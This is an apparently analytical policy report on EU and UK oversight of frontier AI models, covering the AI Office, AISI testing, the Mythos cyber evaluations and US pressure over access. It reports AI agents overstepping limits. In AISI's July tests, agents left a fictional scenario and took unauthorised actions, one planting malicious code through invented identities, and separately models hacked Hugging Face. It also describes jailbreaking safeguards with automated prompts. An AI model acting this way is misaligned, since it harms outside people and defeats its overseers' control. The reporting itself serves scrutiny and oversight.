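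Thirty-six people could send letters to 30 companies, but they would find it much harder to read the answers closely, follow new releases and run their own tests of several frontier models at once. Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and can hire outside experts, which helps, but few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and the developers are competing to hire them.

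The scientific panel adds expertise and has a formal role in triggering evaluations. Its chair is now Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubted after the Paris summit that cooperation could work without the US, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of The Future Society. Both criticised the summit from outside government, and both can now help start an official examination of an American company's model. Safety organisations in most allied countries have less direct influence. The panel still needs evidence to support a warning, and the companies hold most of it.

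The shortage of staff matters more because the strictest duties depend on companies' own statements. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results. Uuk reports that they also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests by evaluating models and, where necessary, fining companies and removing models from the market. A small unit could do this for one or two models that worried it, but not routinely for every major release.

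National regulators will not fill the gap, because only the Commission supervises the models underlying AI products. They check many of the products themselves, and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their point of contact. Central supervision at least spares the AI Office the delays of data protection law, where cases against American companies often wait on one national authority.

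### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, identifies five conditions for it. The EU's market must be too valuable for companies to leave, its regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and following one standard worldwide must be cheaper for them than making a separate European product.

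The EU market probably meets the first condition. The EU has about 450 million people, and among the leading American developers only Meta has refused to sign any part of the code, which suggests that the others plan to stay. The rules are also stricter than California's on outside evaluation and protection against theft, though companies choose their own limits for acceptable risk. The enforcement condition is in doubt for now because the office has few staff and has not yet ordered an American developer to change a model.

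A company would not escape the EU's rules on sales by moving its offices, because those rules apply to any company that sells to customers in the EU. But most of the EU's rules already don't apply to a laboratory in California that experiments on an unreleased model, so it has no need to move to avoid them.

The last condition holds for safeguards built in during training and for protection against theft, but not for paperwork. Companies can also vary filters and release dates by country, and they routinely block access from whole countries.

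Some American developers have already kept products out of Europe for a time. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in the US in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold Llama models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Data protection law was a large part of Meta's complaint, so these cases are weak evidence about the AI Act itself, but they show that a developer can respond to European rules by delaying the European version without changing the American one.

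A model that a company restricts everywhere poses a different problem. In the spring of 2026, European officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was supplying only to selected users because of its skill at finding software flaws. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering the EU access to a new model. KFGO reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, described "good exchanges" with Anthropic but would not predict whether the company would grant access. According to IAPP, Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

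Regnier said that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if it needed to, once its powers began in August. Doing so would be a good test of Article 92. It would also show how far the EU's authority depends on a product being on sale, because a company that keeps a dangerous model away from European customers has less to lose in Europe. Withholding the model may be right for safety, but it leaves European officials knowing less about it than American officials do.

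In September, OpenAI introduced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed more cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, changes that could benefit people outside Europe. The Commission had warned the industry earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. But independent researchers had just exposed the RubyGems incident, and OpenAI's employees and competitors were also demanding better safety practices. European pressure may have contributed, but it was probably not the main cause.

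### Pressure from Washington and doubts in Brussels

The Trump administration has treated European digital rules as a trade issue. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and to limit exports of American chips to them. After the EU fined X that December, US trade officials threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind many of the rules, from entering the United States.

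These threats give the Commission a reason to hesitate regardless of a case's merits. A tariff could cost European carmakers more than any AI fine would bring in, and member states with large exports would be quick to point this out. Europe also depends on American chips and models. On 14 July, two weeks after Washington restored foreigners' access to Fable 5, a European Parliament committee questioned Anthropic about US control over access to frontier models, White reports for the IAPP. An EU order to withdraw a model would also cut off European businesses' access, as Washington's restriction did.

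Some of the EU's retreat had domestic causes. In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, which industry had long opposed, and it was already cutting regulation in the name of competitiveness, though the timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Vance.

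The decision removed one way of holding developers to account that did not depend on the AI Office. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led the Parliament's work on the directive, said after the hacks that the Commission had neglected liability and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted. His criticism is more significant because he belongs to the same party as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.

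The Commission followed with the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that it proposed in November 2025. "High-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, were due to face strict requirements from August 2026. The Omnibus changed the timetable and some of the rules:

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
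| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | New ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Systems built by a company on its own general-purpose model | AI Office becomes the sole supervisor |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Unchanged, in force since 2 August 2026 |

The delays gave relief to employers, banks and manufacturers, but frontier developers still faced the same duties on the same date. This is evidence against the idea that the EU was dismantling the whole Act under American pressure. The extra supervisory work is a drawback, because the AI Office's small staff must do it alongside their work on frontier safety.

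Leicht had good reasons to predict that the EU would not keep up burdensome enforcement over American objections, given the threats over trade and the Commission's own doubts. The New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone.

The Commission's conduct since August is some evidence that the EU can enforce its rules on American developers. It began enforcement on schedule, asked American companies for information and asked again when it found the first answers unsatisfactory. Virkkunen said publicly that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite US resistance. Threats have not stopped the Commission from penalising American companies under other laws either. According to Fortune (2026), the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology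 companies in the week before the AI Act's enforcement team started work.

But Leicht's prediction was about burdensome enforcement, and a request for information is a light burden for a company the size of OpenAI. A harder test would come if the Commission insisted on examining a model against its developer's wishes, or ordered changes that delayed a profitable product. The Hugging Face hack gives the Commission an unusually good first case, because the victim was an American company and members of Congress have themselves proposed ways to shut down dangerous models. Washington would find it awkward to defend OpenAI over the hack, but it would object much more strongly if the EU blocked an American model over a risk that had not yet harmed anyone.

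## The UK AI Security Institute and testing by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical experts but no legal power over any developer, so it tests closed American models only because the companies let it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can order a recall but has about 40 people to examine the most capable models. AISI's tests have taught the British government a great deal about the American models, often before the public could use them, but there is much less evidence that they have kept a dangerous one off the market.

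### Origins, staff and money

AISI grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing quickly and would profoundly affect jobs and national security. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace had surprised even them. He announced the institute at Bletchley Park that November and has since argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

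The institute has been close to the industry from the start. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Its staff come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not plan to stay, so AISI has to keep finding replacements.

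By May 2026 the British government had backed AISI with £360 million. CAISI, its American counterpart, was to receive about $10 million that year. In October the British government added £120 million, a third of the earlier total, for testing new systems, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

When the government set up the institute, it promised the institute priority access to Britain's new AI supercomputers. These are useful for research and for testing models that anyone can download, but the institute still needs a developer's permission to test a closed model, because the company keeps the model on machines it controls. Tests of closed models also use a lot of computing. In one cyber exercise in April 2026, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

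### What the new name changed

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described its work to Parliament as a matter of national security and protecting citizens from crime (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Britain dropped fairness from its testing body's priorities a few weeks before Washington did.

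The tests changed much less. In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported on whether five public models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions on their own. Two years later its staff were still studying cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and were also studying manipulation and whether models notice they are being tested and behave differently.

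The institute's agenda also still included loss of control. In a letter about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. The mission that the US government gave CAISI four months later did not separately mention that danger. The new British name may have made the institute easier to defend to the Trump administration, but the change mainly set back people worried about discrimination rather than those worried about catastrophe.

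### From an agreement to a published result

AISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Marta Granados Hernández wrote in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that AISI had recently reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before release. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing internal tools and details of their safeguards. For some tests, AISI can also use a model with safeguards switched off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

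The companies do not tell AISI how they trained and built their models, according to The New York Times. A tester can therefore find a worrying behaviour without knowing what caused it, or whether the company's fix removed the cause or only hid the behaviour.

Some tests measure a model's abilities, and others measure how hard it is to get past its safeguards. A reporter watched a team of four test the safeguards of an unnamed chatbot by asking it about anthrax. It refused to answer at first, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave detailed instructions. Another attempt took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

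Developers get the findings and a chance to act on them before release. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said they "try to fix it, report something back to us". Government testers can also use national security information that the companies do not have, which matters most in tests related to weapons.

AISI publishes some of its results but shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has a good reason, since a full description of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But this secrecy means outsiders cannot tell whether AISI withheld a result to protect the public or to spare a company embarrassment.

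If a result is bad, AISI can warn the developer, ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body. It cannot delay the release, order a repair or insist on testing the repaired model. *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee has recommended legal powers to fill these gaps. In September 2026 the committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

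AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's consent because anyone can download them. The institute reports on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The short gap limits what testing by consent can achieve. If AISI helps an American company strengthen its safeguards against hackers, the benefit may last only about half a year before those hackers can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards.

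### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it supplied only to selected users. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing, and it published its results six days later.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

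These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many steps. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos was the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

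With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with any true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress because it also includes the attempts that fell short.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no defenders watching for intruders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems rather than the industrial equipment. CEPA therefore overstated AISI's findings when it summarized them as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical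 infrastructure".

An independent result was valuable because Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI had no product to sell, and its figures supported part of Anthropic's claim but also showed the limits.

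In the same month, British ministers sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyberattacks, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos, so the test's main use was to help people outside the company judge how urgently they needed to improve their defences.

The result was out of date within weeks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, beat both ranges. The institute then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2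 Astra solved it in all 12 runs.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
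| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December results show how quickly a government has to replace its tests, but not what a member of the public could get either model to do, because AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

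### The tests that went wrong in July 2026

In the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, AISI lost control of some of its own tests. It was giving a fictional hacking scenario to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Some of the agents went beyond the scenario and acted against real people and organisations. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* identifies the models in the tests as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

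AISI ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the attempts, about one in twelve, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knew of no harm outside the laboratory, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

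Out-Law reports that AISI had switched off some safeguards for the tests and deliberately given the agents internet access, but had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often the public versions of these models would misbehave, but better evidence that capable agents can stray outside a task when nobody has spelled out its limits. Many customers will also use agents without spelling out limits.

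AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, the last day of the tests. The institute stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems. Later that day it cut off all access to the models and briefed the NCSC. It published its account about a week later.

The incident was a serious failure of containment. A laboratory that runs powerful models without their usual safeguards needs to isolate them at least as well as it would expect a developer to, and AISI took up to three days to notice the problem. It did publish the numbers and a technical paper, while OpenAI sent the EU no formal report on the RubyGems incident. But the containment failure embarrassed mostly AISI itself, so its openness is only weak evidence that it would publish something that embarrassed a developer alone.

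### Open-source tools, grants and outside evaluators

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A tester uses it to write a set of tasks, give them to any model and grade the answers, and others can repeat the same test later. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. Inspect is a good example of provisional substitution because no developer can withdraw it and a future US regulator could also adopt it. It would remain useful even if AISI lost its early access to models.

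The institute also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers included the Canadian government's institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The fund can pay for research that no single company would do for itself, but it also gives AISI a financial partner among the companies it tests.

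Safety organisations work with AISI partly by supplying staff, such as GovAI alumni. They also cover risks that need different skills. METR focuses on whether models could copy themselves and operate without people, and Apollo Research, a London company, on whether models deceive their users. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA he doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

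Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help private testing firms become trusted suppliers, with Inspect as a common tool and certification from the national accreditation body. They argue that the institute should rely less on early access to models, since American non-profits and other public bodies increasingly compete for the same role. The government has moved in this direction. In October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

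### The argument that expertise buys influence

Supporters of testing by consent think that Britain can gain influence over AI through knowledge, without first passing a law. tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, makes a version of this argument, that Britain's early investment in AISI is now paying off because developers trust it to evaluate dangerous capabilities. The full argument has four premises:

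1. A government needs its own experts to understand frontier models.
2. Developers will show their models to experts who can tell them something useful.
3. Developers will act on what the experts find.
4. Other governments will listen to a country that knows what the models can do.

The need for experts is hardly in doubt. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister compares AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He says Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state hired inspectors. The EU's small safety unit has a similar difficulty today. But the first factory inspectors enforced an Act of Parliament, so his comparison supports having a law as well as experts.

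There is also good evidence that developers are willing to show AISI their models, within limits. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). No British law required this, and a company forced to cooperate might have been less willing to share its internal tools. Despite its usefulness, AISI lost its early access for 17 days in September 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold back new models.

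Other governments have taken an interest in AISI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, met Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. After the Mythos evaluation, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI has most clearly influenced Britain's own government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whom AISI had briefed on the growing risks, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This interest does not necessarily change what American companies do.

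#### Cases in which a test changed a release

The best example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before the launch that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. This benefited people everywhere, because OpenAI sold the repaired model worldwide. It is also the kind of change a company has most reason to accept, because the faults were specific, OpenAI could repair them before launch, and leaving them in place would have been very hard to defend.

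Fable 5 is a less encouraging case. The US government forced it off the market within days of its release, even though AISI had helped test its safeguards. If US officials were right about the danger, the early testing missed something important, though no set of tests can find every weakness. If Anthropic was right that the recall was unnecessary, the British test did not influence US officials enough to prevent it.

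There seems to be no public case in which AISI's findings led a company to cancel a model or postpone it for long. AISI may have achieved this in private, but the known cases suggest only that developers will fix specific faults when doing so is easy.

#### Whether dependence on goodwill softens the findings

The main objection is that a tester who needs companies' permission will try to keep it. AISI could do this without falsifying anything, by choosing milder wording, leaving an awkward result unpublished, or spending its time on subjects that companies are happy to discuss. Staff who expect to return to the industry might do this without noticing. The government's financial ties to developers are also growing. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give up to £200 million in free use of their models to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in the same package as AISI's extra £120 million.

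Some of AISI's conduct suggests that it does speak plainly, since a body anxious to please developers would probably put its warnings more gently. AISI has reported major gaps in every leading model it tested. In November 2026 its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

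But these warnings mostly concern the whole industry, and many of the companies' own employees say similar things. The Mythos evaluation is also weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic was already saying publicly that its model was dangerous. A finding that a model is very good at hacking can even serve as advertising. Stronger evidence would be AISI publicly advising against a release that a developer badly wanted. It does not appear to have done so, and because it keeps much of its work private, outsiders cannot know whether it has ever had reason to.

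## Access refused and the case for compulsory testing in Britain

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked American developers to make Britain wait for new models. AISI regained access in October, but by then several parliamentary committees were asking whether the law should require developers to submit their models for testing. Such a law could stop a company from refusing for its own reasons, but would be much weaker if the US government wanted the company to refuse.

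### The launch of Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 went on general sale. Mythos 5.1, which lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks, went only to selected American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, but that comparable American bodies had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. In 2024 a Commons committee was already "concerned" by suggestions that AISI could not get unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported.

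AISI had a particular reason to want to test Mythos 5.1, because its predecessor, Mythos 5, was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's July tests. In one of them, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that in Anthropic's own simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. AISI could have checked that result independently before customers got the model.

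The institute also lost an unusually close view of the model's development. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that government researchers received its systems at several stages, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Testing after launch can still find faults, but the developer can no longer fix them before anyone uses the model.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. The British government avoided criticising the company, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with it. The spokesperson added that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

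### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official also gave the reason that "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

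The security reason has some merit, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and delaying AISI's access gives them less time to prepare.

The White House's request is well established, but whether it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 is less certain, because the reports do not give its date. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes the request as an order that prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic's launch announcement is consistent with that account, saying the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic might also have been wary of AISI after the July tests, since it had paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. But it never gave this as a reason, and pressure from Washington seems the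 more likely explanation.

The White House had made similar requests before. In June, the same office and one other asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). That month, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports.

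On 11 October the Telegraph reported (summarised by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026) that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give AISI early access without defying Washington. Butcher attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October the British government announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models, following work with developers and the US government. The announcement did not name Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received that model.

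The report of the reversal came seventeen days after the report of the request, and by then Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks. The two governments have not published any terms, so outsiders do not know whether AISI must still wait for American testers to finish, or whether Washington has promised not to interrupt AISI's access again.

### One company's decision or a wider policy

When the news about Mythos 5.1 broke, the best evidence that Anthropic had simply made its own decision was that OpenAI had let AISI test its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, at almost the same time. The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next frontier model to see whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

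Within three weeks, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the White House request to these launches. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company complied. But because the request went to both companies, it is hard to treat Mythos 5.1 as one company's choice. GPT-6 Astra may also have been compatible with the American policy, if US testers had finished testing it before AISI began.

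British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but the evidence suggests that the US government was more responsible for the loss of access. Both companies had given AISI early access until Washington intervened. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thought the loss was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

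The October reversal is some evidence against McBride, since the administration gave up the restriction quickly when an ally objected. But his argument doesn't require every refusal to be permanent. If AISI's access depends on whether a minister can successfully lobby the White House, Britain cannot count on it for the next dangerous model.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the case a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. By making AISI wait, Washington also risked not having the better-equipped institute's findings before launch. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He was right that AISI had no remedy, but mandatory testing is a less obvious solution when the company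 might have been willing to share the model and its own government was preventing it.

### The promised bill and ControlAI's campaign

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to place binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. A year later it had not published a bill. When an MP asked in June 2025 when the proposals would come, the minister Chris Bryant replied that the government would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals" (Hansard). That September Narayan wrote that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, a medical regulator can check an AI product for hospitals, but no regulator is responsible for checking the frontier model the product runs on.

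ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, used its briefings to build support for the missing law. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They came from several parties and included peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That was a large number for a small group to recruit, but it takes little for a politician to add their name to a campaign. Many of the supporters have no vote in the House of Commons, where the government controls most of the time for debating bills.

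ControlAI's central demand, a ban on superintelligence, goes much further than compulsory testing. Narayan answered calls for a ban at an event at Labour's 2026 conference, where he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that it lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

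*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Another lawyer pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a company that makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The same problem limits Narayan's supposed ban, since British copyright law does little to stop a developer from training a model in the United States and selling it to British customers.

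### Parliament's questions and the minister's answers

The accidents of July 2026, when models broke out of tests at OpenAI and AISI, made the question of a law more urgent. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a statutory duty. He had told MPs on 8 July that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Eight weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests.

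Three parliamentary committees increased the pressure in September:

- On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Her letter is in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
- In the middle of the month the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports.
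- On 22 September the business committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether pre-release testing should be legally mandatory.

Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Officials had agreed to let him do both if he stayed out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister. Clifford resigned from ARIA four days after the job became public. The case shows how close the government is to a company whose consent AISI needs, though it does not involve AISI's test results.

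In a letter to the business committee on 23 September, the minister wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). This did not commit the government to drafting a bill, although it had been promising legislation since 2024.

### The October security measures

On 12 October, a day after the news that AISI's access had returned, the government announced new security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government would use frontier AI to protect more of its computer systems, after two pilots had helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, because such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually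 plan for. The government also promised support for AI verification, meaning ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested a model.

The main legal proposal concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Telegraph had expected Narayan to announce amendments requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. In the official announcement, the government said only that it would "explore" stronger rules and look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses.

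Reports of near misses would be valuable, and the EU's code of practice does not require them. But the bill mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A hospital can report that an AI agent attacked its network, but not that a model nearly escaped from a laboratory in California. Unless the government extends the duty to frontier developers, it will miss the incidents that give the earliest warning of loss of control.

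In his speech that day Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. None of the measures would let the government stop a developer that disagreed with it about those risks.

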